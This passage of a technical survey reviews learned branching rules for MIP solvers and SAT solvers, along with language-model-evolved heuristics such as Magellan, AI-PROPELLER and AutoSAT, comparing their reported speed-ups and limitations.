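| Maximum independent set: find the most points in a network with no two linked | 2,046 | 2,024 | 2,675 | 2,997 |

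The network was faster on average in all four families, but its lead on independent-set problems was negligible, and it solved only 29 of them, while SCIP's rule solved 42. On medium-sized independent-set problems, the network took 193 seconds, compared with 111 for SCIP's rule.

In facility location, the network was faster than SCIP's rule even though its trees were three times as large. One reason is that SCIP's rule spends time on strong branching. Another is that a trial relaxation sometimes proves a case impossible, and SCIP then shrinks the problem without counting a node. Bayramoğlu and colleagues therefore avoid comparing SCIP's node counts with those of learned rules, so solving times are better evidence than node counts.

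The network also had the advantage of training on the same kind of problem it was tested on, while SCIP's rule has to work on every kind. Gupta, Gasse and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Hybrid Models for Learning to Branch* that such a comparison isn't completely fair.

In *Lookback for Learning to Branch*, Gupta, Khalil and colleagues (2022) noticed that strong branching's best variable at a node was often its second-best at the parent node, a simple pattern that the network also missed. Training the network to follow this pattern more closely made search trees up to 22% smaller and solving times up to 15% shorter.

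### Running without a graphics processor

Gasse and colleagues ran their network on a high-end graphics processor, but most people run solvers on ordinary processors. The hybrid-models paper tested the network on both. On medium-sized set-covering problems, the network took 54 seconds with a graphics processor and 242 without one, while SCIP's rule took 95. The network produced identical trees with and without the graphics processor, so the whole difference between its two times came from how long it took to make each decision.

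Gupta and colleagues therefore ran the graph network only once, at the root of the tree. This was reasonable because the problems further down have much the same structure as the original. For each variable, the graph network computes two lists of numbers, β and γ. At every later node, a small, fast network takes some easily computed properties of each candidate and uses the two lists to adjust its intermediate results h:

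h ← β × h + γ

On the same set-covering problems, this hybrid took 64 seconds on an ordinary processor. Its trees were about 12% larger than the full network's, but it made each decision much faster. On the largest auction problems, however, it was slightly slower than SCIP's rule, at 217 seconds compared with 211.

*Branching Strategies Based on Subgraph GNNs* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2024) proves that a more powerful kind of graph network can approximate strong-branching scores. But it effectively runs a separate copy of the basic network for each variable, so a problem with 1,000 variables takes about 1,000 times as much computation. In tests it often ran out of memory, and it solved problems more slowly without reliably producing smaller trees.

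In April 2026, Bayramoğlu and colleagues showed that a branching model doesn't need a neural network at all. They started with 101 properties of each candidate variable, dropped those that hardly varied, and added the squares and pairwise products of the rest. Their model predicts the strong-branching score as a weighted sum of these terms. Training chooses the weights β to minimize:

½ Σ (score − predicted score)² + λ Σ |β|

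The second part penalizes every weight that isn't 0, so training keeps only terms that improve the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. The trained models had 1,282 to 2,043 weights, less than 4% of the 64,000 in the graph network. Versions trained on less data had as few as 297.

Such a model is also easier to inspect. When Bayramoğlu and colleagues limited the models to about 500 weights, all 20 included the product of the variable's distances to the whole numbers just below and just above it. For the workshop's 3.25 cabinets this is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, and for its 1.875 desks it is about 0.11. Strong branching also preferred cabinets, although in a real model this term is only one of many.

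The sparse models matched strong branching's choices less often than the graph network did, for example 58% of the time versus 62% on set covering, but they were still faster overall. The next table gives average times in seconds on large problems.

| Problem family | SCIP's rule | Sparse model, trained on small problems | Sparse model, trained on large problems | Graph network, ordinary processor | Graph network, graphics processor |
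|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 1,281 | 1,196 | 1,205 | 3,250 | 1,515 |
| Combinatorial auction | 137 | 110 | 103 | 160 | 120 |
| Facility location | 633 | 589 | 561 | 717 | 640 |
| Maximum independent set | 1,173 | 974 | 500 | 1,982 | 1,818 |

The graph network was trained only on small problems, so the fairest comparison is with the sparse model that was also trained only on small problems. The sparse model was faster in every family. This may be partly because it ran through SCIP's own programming interface, while the graph network needed separate machine-learning libraries.

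The size of the training problems made the biggest difference for independent set. The sparse model trained on large problems solved 40 of 100 within the hour, about as many as SCIP's rule (41), while the one trained on small problems solved 34 and the graph network 20. Training on large problems is practical for sparse models because they need little data. For set covering, solving about six large problems provided enough, whereas the graph network's training data came from more than 7,000 small ones.

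### Finding good plans quickly

A better branching rule mainly helps the solver prove how good a solution is, but someone with a deadline may care more about getting a good solution soon. In *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks*, Nair, Bartunov and colleagues (2020) built a component for each purpose. Neural Branching imitates strong branching on problems with up to about a million variables. Ordinary strong branching was too slow to produce training data for the largest problems, so they used an approximate version that solves many trial relaxations at once on GPUs.

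Neural Diving guesses part of the plan and leaves the rest to SCIP:

1. Before training, SCIP solves example problems and saves every valid plan it finds, including ones that aren't optimal.
2. A graph network learns to predict how likely each yes-or-no variable is to be "yes" in a good plan. Better plans count for more in training.
3. On a new problem, the program draws values for some of the variables and fixes them. A second output of the network determines which ones, and the target share can range from 10% to 95%.
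4. SCIP solves the smaller problem that remains. The program can try several sets of guesses in parallel.

Any plan that SCIP finds this way meets all the original constraints, but it may not be the best one. Suppose Neural Diving fixes the number of desks in the 27-hour workshop at 1. SCIP then proves that the best plan with exactly 1 desk has 3 cabinets and earns 19, but the best plan overall earns 23. If Neural Diving instead fixes the number of desks at 4, SCIP can't find a valid plan, even though the original problem has one, because 4 desks need 8 sheets of wood, more than the workshop has.

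To prove optimality, the solver needs a bound that covers the whole original problem. Branch-and-bound provides one, whether the branching rule is learned or hand-written.

| What has happened | What the user gets | What the solver has proved |
|---|---|---|
| SCIP finds no valid plan with the guessed values | No plan | Nothing about the original problem |
| SCIP solves the smaller problem completely | A valid plan | It is the best plan with those guessed values |
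| Branch-and-bound on the original problem stops early | A valid plan, if the solver has found one, and a bound | The plan is within a known distance of the optimum |
| Branch-and-bound continues until the plan's value equals the bound | A valid plan | The plan is optimal |

Even if Neural Diving finds the plan worth 23 straight away, the original relaxation still allows a profit of up to 23.75. The solver closes this gap of 0.75, or about 3%, by branching on cabinets. Finding the plan early also helps with branching, because the solver can discard any case whose bound is no better than 23.

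Nair and colleagues added both components to SCIP, training separate networks for each dataset, and compared it with SCIP with its settings tuned for each dataset. On three of the five datasets with the largest problems, the average gap after a long run was 1.5, 2 and 10,000 times smaller with the learned components. On a fourth, SCIP with these components reached a gap of 10% five times as fast, and on the fifth it did about as well as tuned SCIP. The datasets included two from Google's operations and MIPLIB, a public collection of problems from many fields.

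### What production solvers use

*Learning To Scale Mixed-Integer Programs* (Berthold and Hendel, 2021) reports that FICO Xpress, a commercial solver, has had a learned component on by default since May 2020. The component chooses how to scale a problem, not which variable to branch on. Scaling multiplies the problem's rows and columns by constants to make the numbers in them similar in size. Neither of the two standard scaling methods is always better, so Xpress tries both, measures how widely the resulting numbers are spread, and uses a simple linear formula to predict which version will cause fewer numerical difficulties. The choice affects rounding errors but doesn't change the problem's true optimum.

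In the lecture slides *Machine Learning in MIP Solvers*, Berthold (2024) reports that on numerically difficult problems, the learned choice reduced failures of the two main versions of the simplex method, which solves linear relaxations, by 64% and 67%. The slides also describe a second model that warns users when a problem is likely to be numerically unstable. In a test on 1,558 problems, it missed 2 of the 130 unstable ones and gave 35 unnecessary warnings. A third model predicts whether adding cuts deep in the search tree will save time. It changed the solver's behavior on 480 of 5,331 problems, which then took 15% less time, but the average saving over all the problems was 2%.

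Other solvers' release notes show no comparable shift to learned components. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, a November 2025 report on SCIP's latest major release, lists improved branching strategies, two new heuristics and a mode for exact solving among the main changes, but no trained model. Gurobi highlights a faster simplex method and new ways of finding good plans in version 14.0 of its commercial solver, released in November 2026, but describes none of these as learned. Its list isn't exhaustive, and the company could use trained models without advertising them. Gurobi does promote a machine-learning feature, but that feature lets users include their own trained model in a problem as a constraint, for example to predict how a factory will respond to different settings, and doesn't guide the solver's search.

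Graphics processors have become less unusual in this field. Since version 13.0, Gurobi has offered a method for linear programs that can run on one, though it uses a CPU by default. A branching network would still have to save more solving time than it takes to run at every node.

### Why so little research reaches the solvers

Berthold lists dozens of research papers on machine learning for optimization and notes that general-purpose solvers use only a few of the methods by default. A bad branching rule leaves the guarantee of correctness intact, so the difficulty is solving problems that have little in common faster than rules that experts have refined for decades. Berthold writes that even a single-digit percentage improvement on such a mixed collection is a celebrated success.

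Scaling was an easier target for learning than branching. There were only two methods to choose between, experts already knew which properties of a problem mattered, and there was no good hand-written rule to beat. Branching has many candidates at every node, and its hand-written rules are already good.

Learned branching rules also transfer poorly. Even within one family, Gasse and colleagues saw performance fall on problems larger than those in their tables, though training on medium-sized problems restored it. The hybrid model at first did badly on larger independent-set problems because it had overfitted the small ones. A vendor's customers bring problems from entirely different families, and an average saving of 5% doesn't help a customer whose overnight planning run suddenly takes two days.

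Nair and colleagues' results on MIPLIB suggest that training on a varied collection of problems can help. Another approach is to train a new model for each problem, so that it doesn't have to transfer to others. Bayramoğlu and colleagues describe a 2016 method that records strong-branching scores early in a run, trains a simple model on them and uses it for the rest of that run. The method was competitive with a leading commercial solver on a MIPLIB benchmark.

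Companies that solve similar problems every day have more reason to use learned branching than solver vendors do. They can train on their own past problems and test the result on new ones before relying on it. With a sparse model, they might need only a few dozen solved examples and no graphics processor.

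## Learning to guide SAT solvers

SAT solvers learned from experience long before anyone combined them with neural networks. A solver adjusts how it ranks the variables after every conflict, then discards what it has learned when the run ends. A network trained beforehand can carry knowledge from one problem to another, but it has to improve on rules that already adapt to each problem.

### Learning during the run

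VSIDS, the counting rule from the first section, stands for "variable state independent decaying sum", and the decay lets the rule adapt. In a common version, each variable has an activity score. After each conflict, the solver multiplies every score by a decay factor, often 0.95, and adds 1 to the score of each variable in the clause it has just learned. At the next decision, it picks the unassigned variable with the highest score. The table shows an example with three variables and invented starting scores.

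| Conflict | Variables in the learned clause | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | A |
| 1 | B, C | 3.80 | 3.85 | 1.00 | B |
| 2 | C | 3.61 | 3.66 | 1.95 | B |
| 3 | C | 3.43 | 3.47 | 2.85 | B |
| 4 | C | 3.26 | 3.30 | 3.71 | C |

Four conflicts are enough for C to overtake two variables with a long record. In practice, solvers leave the old scores unchanged and add a slightly larger amount after each successive conflict, which gives the same order with much less work than multiplying every score.

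A rule this simple takes up very little of the running time. *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of MiniSat, a small open-source solver, spent 88.9% of its time on propagation, 9.2% on analyzing conflicts and 1.9% on choosing variables. A rule that took 100 times as long per choice would nearly triple the total time unless it also shortened the search.

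Liang, Ganesh and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Rate Based Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers*, treated the choice of variable as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and has to find out which ones pay best while playing them. Here each variable is a machine, and it pays off when it helps the solver learn clauses. Suppose the solver learns L clauses between giving a variable a value and taking it back, and the variable plays a part in P of them. The reward is r = P / L, and the solver updates its estimate Q for that variable:

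Q ← (1 − α) × Q + α × r

The parameter α determines how quickly new results replace old ones. It starts at 0.4 and falls slowly to 0.06. When α is 0.4, a variable with an estimate of 0.10 that contributes to 5 of the next 20 clauses earns a reward of 0.25, and its new estimate is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.16. The solver always picks the variable with the highest estimate, but it still gathers information about the others because variables assigned by propagation earn rewards too.

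Developers of the best solvers soon adopted this method. In 2016, MapleCOMSPS, which combined it with VSIDS, won the main track of the SAT Competition, the field's annual contest, and related solvers won for the next three years. Kissat_MAB, the 2021 winner, used a bandit to choose between two branching rules at each restart, favoring the one that had worked better on the current problem. It was a modified version of Kissat, a solver by Armin Biere's group, which also develops CaDiCaL. Another solver of this kind, AE-Kissat-MAB, came first in 2025 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* describes how its developers also used language models to improve its code.

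### Early networks and the cost of calling them

NeuroSAT, published by Selsam, Lamm and colleagues in 2019, is a graph network that predicts whether a problem has a solution. Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* that its predictions are not proofs and that their accuracy drops quickly on larger problems.

Selsam and Bjørner's NeuroCore, introduced the same year, put a similar network inside ordinary solvers. It predicts which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a set of clauses that can't all be true together, and periodically replaces the solver's activity scores with its predictions. They reported that the modified MiniSat solved 10% more of the 2018 competition's problems. Graph-Q-SAT, also from 2019, learned to branch by trial and error and needed one network call for every decision it guided. As with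 any branching rule, poor choices by these networks could slow the solver but couldn't make its answer wrong.

Calling a network at every decision takes far too long. *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (Tönshoff and Grohe, 2025) reports that the solver Glucose made about 726,000 decisions in 15 seconds on unsatisfiable random problems with 300 variables. *SAT-ACT* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that each NeuroCore call took about 10 milliseconds on a graphics processor, on smaller problems. At that rate, 726,000 calls would take about two hours. Two methods presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 therefore call their networks only once or a few times per problem.

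### RLAF: one call before the search

RLAF stands for "reinforcement learning from algorithm feedback". Before the search starts, its network reads the clauses as a graph and gives each variable x two things: a weight w(x) and a polarity, which is the truth value to try first. From then on, the solver picks the variable with the highest value of

w(x) × score(x)

where score(x) is the solver's own score, such as its VSIDS activity. At the end of the VSIDS example, C led A by 3.71 to 3.26. If A had a weight of 1.5 and C a weight of 1, A would lead by 4.89 to 3.71. C could still overtake A by appearing in more conflicts, so the solver continues to adapt, but the weights affect every decision in the run.

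Nobody knows the best weights for a problem, so Tönshoff and Grohe trained the network by trial and error:

1. Take 100 training problems. For each one, the network proposes a range of likely weights and a probability for each polarity.
2. Draw 40 different sets of weights and polarities for each problem and run the solver with each set, which makes 4,000 runs.
3. Give each run a reward R equal to minus its number of decisions, and compare it with the other runs on the same problem:

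   advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

4. Adjust the network so that sets with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If four runs on one problem took 100, 200, 300 and 400 decisions, their advantages would be about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. RLAF compares the runs with one another, whereas MLGO's policy gradient compared each compilation with LLVM's hand-written rules. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps problems with huge decision counts from dominating the training. Tönshoff and Grohe also tried running time as the reward, but it was too noisy.

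They repeated these steps 2,000 times, for a total of 8 million solver runs. This took one to two days on a machine with one graphics processor and 48 processor cores, and was possible only because the solver finished each training problem in a fraction of a second. They trained a separate network for each solver and type of problem, then tested it on larger or harder problems of the same type. The table gives average times in seconds for the hardest tests, including the time taken by the network call. March is an older solver that examines the consequences of several candidate choices before picking one.

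| Test problems | Glucose | Glucose with RLAF | March | March with RLAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 400 variables, satisfiable | 598 | 187 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Random, 400 variables, unsatisfiable | 1,896 | 1,113 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Coloring 600 linked points with three colors, satisfiable | 25 | 12 | 27 | 19 |
| Coloring 600 linked points with three colors, unsatisfiable | 194 | 155 | 314 | 197 |
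| Attacking a cipher, unsatisfiable | 162 | 65 | 467 | 169 |

RLAF more than doubled Glucose's speed in three of the five rows. On unsatisfiable random problems, Glucose's time fell by 41% but its number of decisions fell by only 6%, so most of the saving must have come from less work per decision. March gained nothing from RLAF on those problems, but even without it, March was about 40 times as fast as Glucose with RLAF. Choosing March over Glucose therefore mattered much more there than adding RLAF to Glucose.

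Tönshoff and Grohe also trained the same kind of network to predict unsatisfiable cores, as NeuroCore does, or backbones, the variables that have the same value in every solution. RLAF sped up Glucose more than either kind of prediction did, except on the smallest satisfiable random problems. On the coloring and cipher problems, most of the variables to which RLAF gave high weights belonged to the unsatisfiable core, although it was not trained on cores. The weights learned with Glucose and with March had correlations between 0.73 and 0.85, which suggests that the networks had learned something about the problems that doesn't depend on the solver.

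### ImitSAT: imitating a run without its mistakes

ImitSAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, learns from finished runs after removing every decision the solver later undid. They call the remaining sequence a KeyTrace. In the dress-code puzzle, the solver first guessed "tie" and had to undo it, so the KeyTrace is "no tie, shirt, hat". A solver that starts with "no tie" derives the shirt by propagation and reaches no conflict.

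On problems with 61 to 100 variables, replaying the KeyTrace took 20% of the decisions in MiniSat's original run, 4% of the propagations and almost none of the conflicts. This makes the KeyTrace an excellent example to imitate, but it can be extracted only after the solver has found a solution. An unsatisfiable problem has no conflict-free run, because the solver must reach conflicts to prove that no solution exists.

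Zhang and colleagues generated 4.7 million random problems, each built around a solution chosen in advance. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next decision from the clauses and the KeyTrace so far. They had to renumber the variables at random during training because otherwise a network trained on small problems memorized their numbers and saved nothing on new problems.

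During a run, the solver uses the network for its first three or five decisions and then returns to VSIDS. It also uses VSIDS if the network selects a variable that already has a value. On small problems, calling the network once, at the first decision, reduced the median number of propagations by 9%, while calling it after three VSIDS decisions made no difference.

With three network calls, ImitSAT reduced the median number of propagations by 17% to 26% on random problems of various sizes. It also transferred to some structured problems it had not trained on, with a reduction of 70% on one family and none on two others. These tests used a Python version of MiniSat and problems with at most 100 variables. Python slows the solver's own work, so network calls take up a smaller share of the running time than they would in a fast solver.

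Sun and colleagues later added several of these methods and their own, SAT-ACT, to CaDiCaL 3.0. The next table shows how the number of conflicts changed. The last two groups of problems imitate two features of industrial problems, clusters of closely related variables and a few variables that appear very often. NeuroCore, Graph-Q-SAT, ImitSAT and SAT-ACT could make up to five calls per run, and RLAF made one.

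| Method | Random | Clustered variables | A few very common variables | Network time per random problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCore | −38% | −6% | −22% | 48 ms |
| Graph-Q-SAT | −24% | −7% | −4% | 103 ms |
| ImitSAT | −0.4% | +1.5% | −1.8% | 73 ms |
| RLAF | −27% | −23% | −20% | 15 ms |
| SAT-ACT | −42% | −21% | −44% | 69 ms |

ImitSAT's advantage almost disappeared in the stronger solver. Sun and colleagues suggest that long sequences of clauses and decisions are hard for its network to model. They were testing competitors of their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The reductions didn't save time either, because CaDiCaL often solves such small problems in milliseconds, which is less time than the network calls take.

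### Harder industrial problems

In March 2026, Eriksson and colleagues studied a simpler kind of advice, in which a network ranks the variables once, before the search, and the solver uses the ranking to set its initial activity scores. They first checked whether the starting order matters by forcing CaDiCaL to begin with a chosen variable and putting the rest in random order. On four industrial problems, the best 10% of first variables made the solver 0.5% to 5.4% faster than the median first variable did.

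Eriksson and colleagues produced training rankings in three ways:

- Solve the problem once and rank the variables by how many conflicts they took part in.
- Run the solver many times with each variable first, and rank the variables by the average number of propagations.
- Start with random orders, swap variables in the best one and keep the improvements.

They trained networks on random problems with 20 to 40 variables. On new random problems with up to 200 variables, the rankings reduced propagations, in some cases by more than half, but the benefit shrank rapidly as the problems grew. On a mixed set of random, combinatorial and pseudo-industrial problems, rankings learned from the second and third methods reduced CaDiCaL's propagations by 10% to 20%, but only on problems that took fewer than about 100,000 propagations. On the main-track problems of the 2024 SAT Competition, the network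 made no significant difference to either CaDiCaL or MiniSat.

Eriksson and colleagues think the main reason is that the solver's own heuristics soon overwrite the advice. The rate at which VSIDS scores decay supports this. With a decay factor of 0.95, a head start of 1 point shrinks to 0.006 after 100 conflicts, and hard problems can involve millions of conflicts. The researchers tried adding the suggested order to MiniSat's scores again at every restart, but on larger problems this was slower than giving the advice once, probably because it interfered with what the solver had learned in the meantime.

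Eriksson and colleagues' other explanation is that a good order is harder to predict for large industrial problems. The training data may also have contributed. Solving such problems repeatedly was impractical, so for the competition test they could use only the first kind of ranking, which had worked less well on the mixed set.

RLAF's weights don't fade like this, because they multiply the score at every decision. But Tönshoff and Grohe didn't test them on competition problems, and they acknowledge that large industrial problems take a lot of memory and computation, especially in training.

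SAT-ACT has competition results. To train it, Sun and colleagues stopped CaDiCaL at various points in a run, tried several variables with both truth values, and let the solver continue from each choice. This resembles strong branching but looks much further ahead. They trained the network to prefer one choice to another only when the measures of search effort didn't contradict each other. The training problems came from the 2017 to 2022 competitions. The solver could call the trained network at most three times per run, and each call took 8 to 10 seconds on an ordinary processor.

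| Competition problems (400 each year) | Solved by CaDiCaL | Solved with SAT-ACT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 251 | 251 |
| 2024 | 264 | 266 |
| 2025 | 253 | 256 |

On the 752 problems that both versions solved, SAT-ACT reduced the total running time by 10%, including the network calls. This is a better result than the ranking network's, but Sun and colleagues limited CaDiCaL to one of its two search modes and turned off some of its preprocessing in both versions. Their unguided version solved 109 unsatisfiable problems, whereas CaDiCaL's entry in the 2025 competition solved 161, according to Codel and colleagues. Slower machines may account for part of that gap. Even so, solving three extra problems is weak evidence that the network would help CaDiCaL without these restrictions.

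### Choosing a clause-deletion rule

A network can also help decide which learned clauses to delete. *NeuroSelect* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a network to choose between two deletion rules before the search starts. The paper argues that using the network to judge each clause could take more computation than solving the problem.

The first is Kissat's standard rule. It always keeps clauses with a very low glue value, which is the number of different decision levels represented in the clause. It ranks the others by glue value and then by length, and deletes those with high values first. The second rule also uses how often each variable has recently triggered propagation. It scores each clause by counting its variables whose frequency exceeds 80% of the highest frequency in the problem. If the highest frequency is 1,000, a clause containing variables with frequencies of 950, 820 and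 300 scores 2. The solver tends to keep clauses with high scores because they are more likely to be useful again.

The new rule was faster than the other on some problems from the 2022 competition and slower on others, so a network could learn when to use each. Choosing a rule for each problem reduced Kissat's average running time on large industrial problems by 5.8%. Like the scaling component in Xpress, NeuroSelect makes one choice between two methods that experts had already designed, and calling the network once is practical without a graphics processor.

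### Why chess engines and LLVM adopted networks first

None of the following recent competition winners is known to use a network trained beforehand to guide its search. Kissat won all three categories of the main track in 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. In 2025, AE-Kissat-MAB won by solving 327 of 400 problems on the competition's machines, ahead of Kissat with 321. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that removes symmetries from a problem.

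One reason is that the existing rules are harder to beat. Stockfish's old evaluation and LLVM's inlining rules stayed the same from one game or program to the next, but VSIDS adjusts itself after every conflict, and a bandit algorithm can switch rules during a run. A network trained on thousands of other problems may be a worse guide to the current one than what the solver has gathered after a few seconds.

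SAT problems also vary much more. Stockfish always plays chess, and Google trained its inliner on the kind of code it compiles. SAT competitions use problems from many fields, and 184 of the 400 in 2025 were new submissions. RLAF's speed-ups came from networks specialized in one type of problem, and such networks are little help when the next problem can come from a different field.

Running the network also takes more computation. Stockfish's first network needed only a small update after most moves, and LLVM's inliner originally received only 11 numbers. A SAT network has to process the whole problem, which may contain millions of variables and clauses, and nobody has found a way to update its output after each decision with as little computation. The 2026 main track also used ordinary processors, ran eight problems at a time on each machine, and gave each solver 32 gigabytes of memory,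 according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

Good training data is scarce for the hard SAT problems that matter most, because finding out whether a different branching order would have helped means solving the problem again, which can take hours. By contrast, Stockfish's developers could get a better score for any position by searching a little deeper, and Google's engineers could compile a module again and measure its size.

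Some problems are hard even with perfect branching. In the pigeonhole problem, n + 1 pigeons must each have a hole to themselves, but there are only n holes. Haken proved in 1985 that any refutation by resolution, the rule behind clause learning, grows exponentially with n. A tool like Satsuma can help by recognizing that the pigeons are interchangeable and adding clauses that rule out equivalent arrangements.

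## Having language models write heuristics as code

A network that guides a solver has to run every time the solver needs advice. A language model can instead write the heuristic in advance as ordinary source code, which then runs as fast as code written by an engineer. The usual method is an evolutionary search:

1. Give a language model the current source code of the heuristic and ask for a changed version.
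2. Compile the program with the new version. If that fails, send the error messages back to the model.
3. Run the program on benchmarks and compute a score.
4. Keep the best versions, show them to the model with their scores, and repeat.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses Gemini models to automate this loop. The search produces a source file instead of a set of weights, and the language model is not used after the search ends.

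### Magellan

*Magellan*, published in January 2026, applies AlphaEvolve to LLVM. Its team included Trofin and Grossman, who had both worked on MLGO. Special comments in a source file mark the block that the model may rewrite.

The team set up the inlining task in two ways. In one, the model writes a function that combines 38 numbers originally prepared for MLGO's network. In the other, the function receives the call and can use any of LLVM's programming interfaces to inspect the surrounding code. In both versions, the function returns yes or no after LLVM's existing legality checks have run.

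The score was the size of a finished Google search application. The search started from a policy that never inlined anything and ran for a day and a half. The best policy based on the 38 numbers made the application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rules did, and the best policy with full access made it 5.23% smaller.

When the model wrote complete policies, including the numbers, more than 65% of the candidates were invalid. The team then had the model leave the thresholds as named settings, and Vizier, Google's tuning program, adjusted them while the rules stayed fixed. This reduced the invalid share to 13%, because a policy that compiles once can run with many different settings. With this change, the search passed 5% in about five hours.

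The evolved policy also reduced the size of more than ten Google programs that were not used in the search, by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the neural network that Google was using. This shows that a short search can match a network that took much more work to build into the compiler. It doesn't show that code is a better form for a policy than weights, because the network was about two years old and the team did not retrain it.

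Speed was harder to improve. The team timed Clang after building it with each candidate policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, again starting from a policy that never inlined, got stuck at 2.4% slower than LLVM's rules. Gemini 3 Pro matched LLVM's rules only after 100 rounds, which took about a week. The search produced a faster Clang than LLVM's rules, by 0.61%, only when Gemini 3 Pro continued from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best policy.

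For register allocation, the model rewrote the rule for the order in which values receive registers. The rule it ended up with gives every value the same priority, so the allocator handles them in the order they arrive. A large search workload ran 0.15% slower with this rule than with LLVM's elaborate one. *Magellan* describes the new rule as matching LLVM's, which is a slight overstatement, but the small difference suggests that the complexity of LLVM's rule improves performance very little on this workload.

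The *Magellan* team intended to add the evolved code to LLVM as if people had written it, according to slides from an October 2025 talk. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) credits the system with "insights" for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%, but doesn't state whether Google ships the evolved code itself.

### Evolving code layout

A program also runs faster if pieces of code that run one after another are close together in memory, because the processor can fetch them with fewer delays. Google's tool Propeller rearranges a program's code using records of which parts run most. It ordered the blocks inside each function but didn't mix blocks from different functions, because a large application can have 40 million blocks, with an enormous number of possible orders.

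In *AI-PROPELLER*, Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Magellan to extend the layout rule across functions. In Clang, for example, one frequently used function was originally about 24 megabytes away from a function it calls. Propeller's existing methods reduced the distance to 25 kilobytes, and the evolved layout reduced it to 0.2 kilobytes.

The search changed three constants in the layout rule:

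| Setting | Hand-written | Evolved for Clang | Tuned for Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence of blocks that the tool may split | 0 | 213 | 53 |
| Longest forward jump it takes into account, in bytes | 1,024 | 3,059 | 2,074 |
| Longest backward jump it takes into account, in bytes | 680 | 1,159 | 1,423 |

It also changed the tool to sort the finished sequences by a single numbering for the whole program, because the old block numbers had meaning only within a function.

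The team scored each candidate by running it on real processors. Noise can easily hide differences this small, so they turned off processor features that vary the speed, fixed the clock at 75% of its maximum and ran every candidate ten times. Repeated runs then differed by only 0.02% to 0.04%. The search took 2.7 days and tried 1,200 combinations of settings.

Clang ran 1.6% faster than with the best existing layout method. When the team put each function's blocks back together, the gain fell to about 0.3%, so most of it came from mixing blocks from different functions. The policy evolved on Clang made no difference to Google Search, which gained 0.23% after separate tuning.

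### Whether this is more than tuning

Derek (2026), in *Re*, a reply on the discussion group comp.compilers, objected that Magellan doesn't invent optimizations and only selects tuning parameters for inlining, a well-established one. Magellan's gains do come from deciding better when to inline, but the model wrote the decision rules as well as the numbers in them. For instance, the evolved size policy weights kinds of instruction differently and has a separate rule for functions that don't write to memory. The objection fits AI-PROPELLER better, because the search there changed three constants and a sorting rule.

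Derek also wrote, incorrectly, that the larger gains were not measured against human-written rules and that the paper never discusses register allocation. The 5.23% gain is relative to LLVM's hand-written rules, and the paper has a short passage on register allocation.

The complaint about missing error bars is fair, at least for speed, because the team calls timing noisy and a gain of 0.61% is hard to judge without a margin of error. Error bars matter less for code size, which has no measurement noise, although a second search might find a better or worse policy.

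### Language models in SAT solvers

Researchers have given language models very different amounts of control over SAT solvers. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) use a small language model with 4 billion parameters only to choose which variable to split on in cube-and-conquer, a method for hard problems. The method splits the problem into a case where that variable is true and a case where it is false. An ordinary solver tries each case for a few seconds, and the method splits any case that is still unsolved.

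To produce training examples, the researchers tried several splits and scored each side by how much it simplified the problem and how little work remained:

R = log(1 + s) / log(1 + s + w)

In this formula, s counts the variables that propagation settled and the clauses it removed, and w counts the decisions and conflicts in a short solver run. The original formula also has a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If s is 99 and w is 900, R is log 100 / log 1,000, or about 0.67. The score for a split is the product of its two R values plus their sum. A split with R values of 0.67 and 0.67 scores 1.78, while one with values of 1 and 0.33 scores 1.67, so the formula favors balanced splits, as the strong-branching score does.

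In five attempts at each of 100 problems, the trained model solved 53 at least once, the same number as the best hand-written rule. But it averaged only 47.4 per attempt, compared with 51.6 for that rule. It solved different problems on different attempts, which helps only if someone can run it several times. It was also slower per decision and could handle only problems with up to 600 variables and 1,000 clauses.

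As with ordinary branching, the guarantee holds whichever variable the model chooses. But a language model can name a variable that doesn't exist, so the researchers' program has to reject invalid answers. It queries the model up to ten times for a valid answer, then abandons the case. A solver that has abandoned a case can still find a solution elsewhere, but it must not report "unsatisfiable".

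*AutoSAT* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, journal version July 2026) has a language model write code for EasySAT, a solver of about 500 lines. The model is allowed to rewrite nine functions, which cover restarts, clause deletion, variable scores and the truth values to try first. The researchers chose EasySAT because its code is only about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 250,000 for Kissat. Tokens are the units in which a language model reads text.

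AutoSAT searches for a separate solver for each family of problems. Its solvers beat a tuned MiniSat on 12 of 19 families and a tuned Kissat on 4. On new register-allocation problems, AutoSAT averaged 1,819 seconds and Kissat 8,890, but on one kind of set-covering problem, AutoSAT averaged 5,387 seconds and Kissat 52. These averages count any problem that a solver fails to finish within 5,000 seconds as 10,000 seconds.

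Some of these gains come from specialization, which people can also do by hand. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) gives the example of GipSAT, a solver researchers adapted to one hardware-checking method. AutoSAT's successor, described in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, applied the approach to a more complex solver and improved on leading solvers by 30%.

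AutoSAT checks new code by having a language model debug it and then running the solver. The described procedure does not check proofs of unsatisfiability. The model may also rewrite the functions that decide when to restart and when to delete clauses, so the limits on restarts that completeness depends on are not in protected code.

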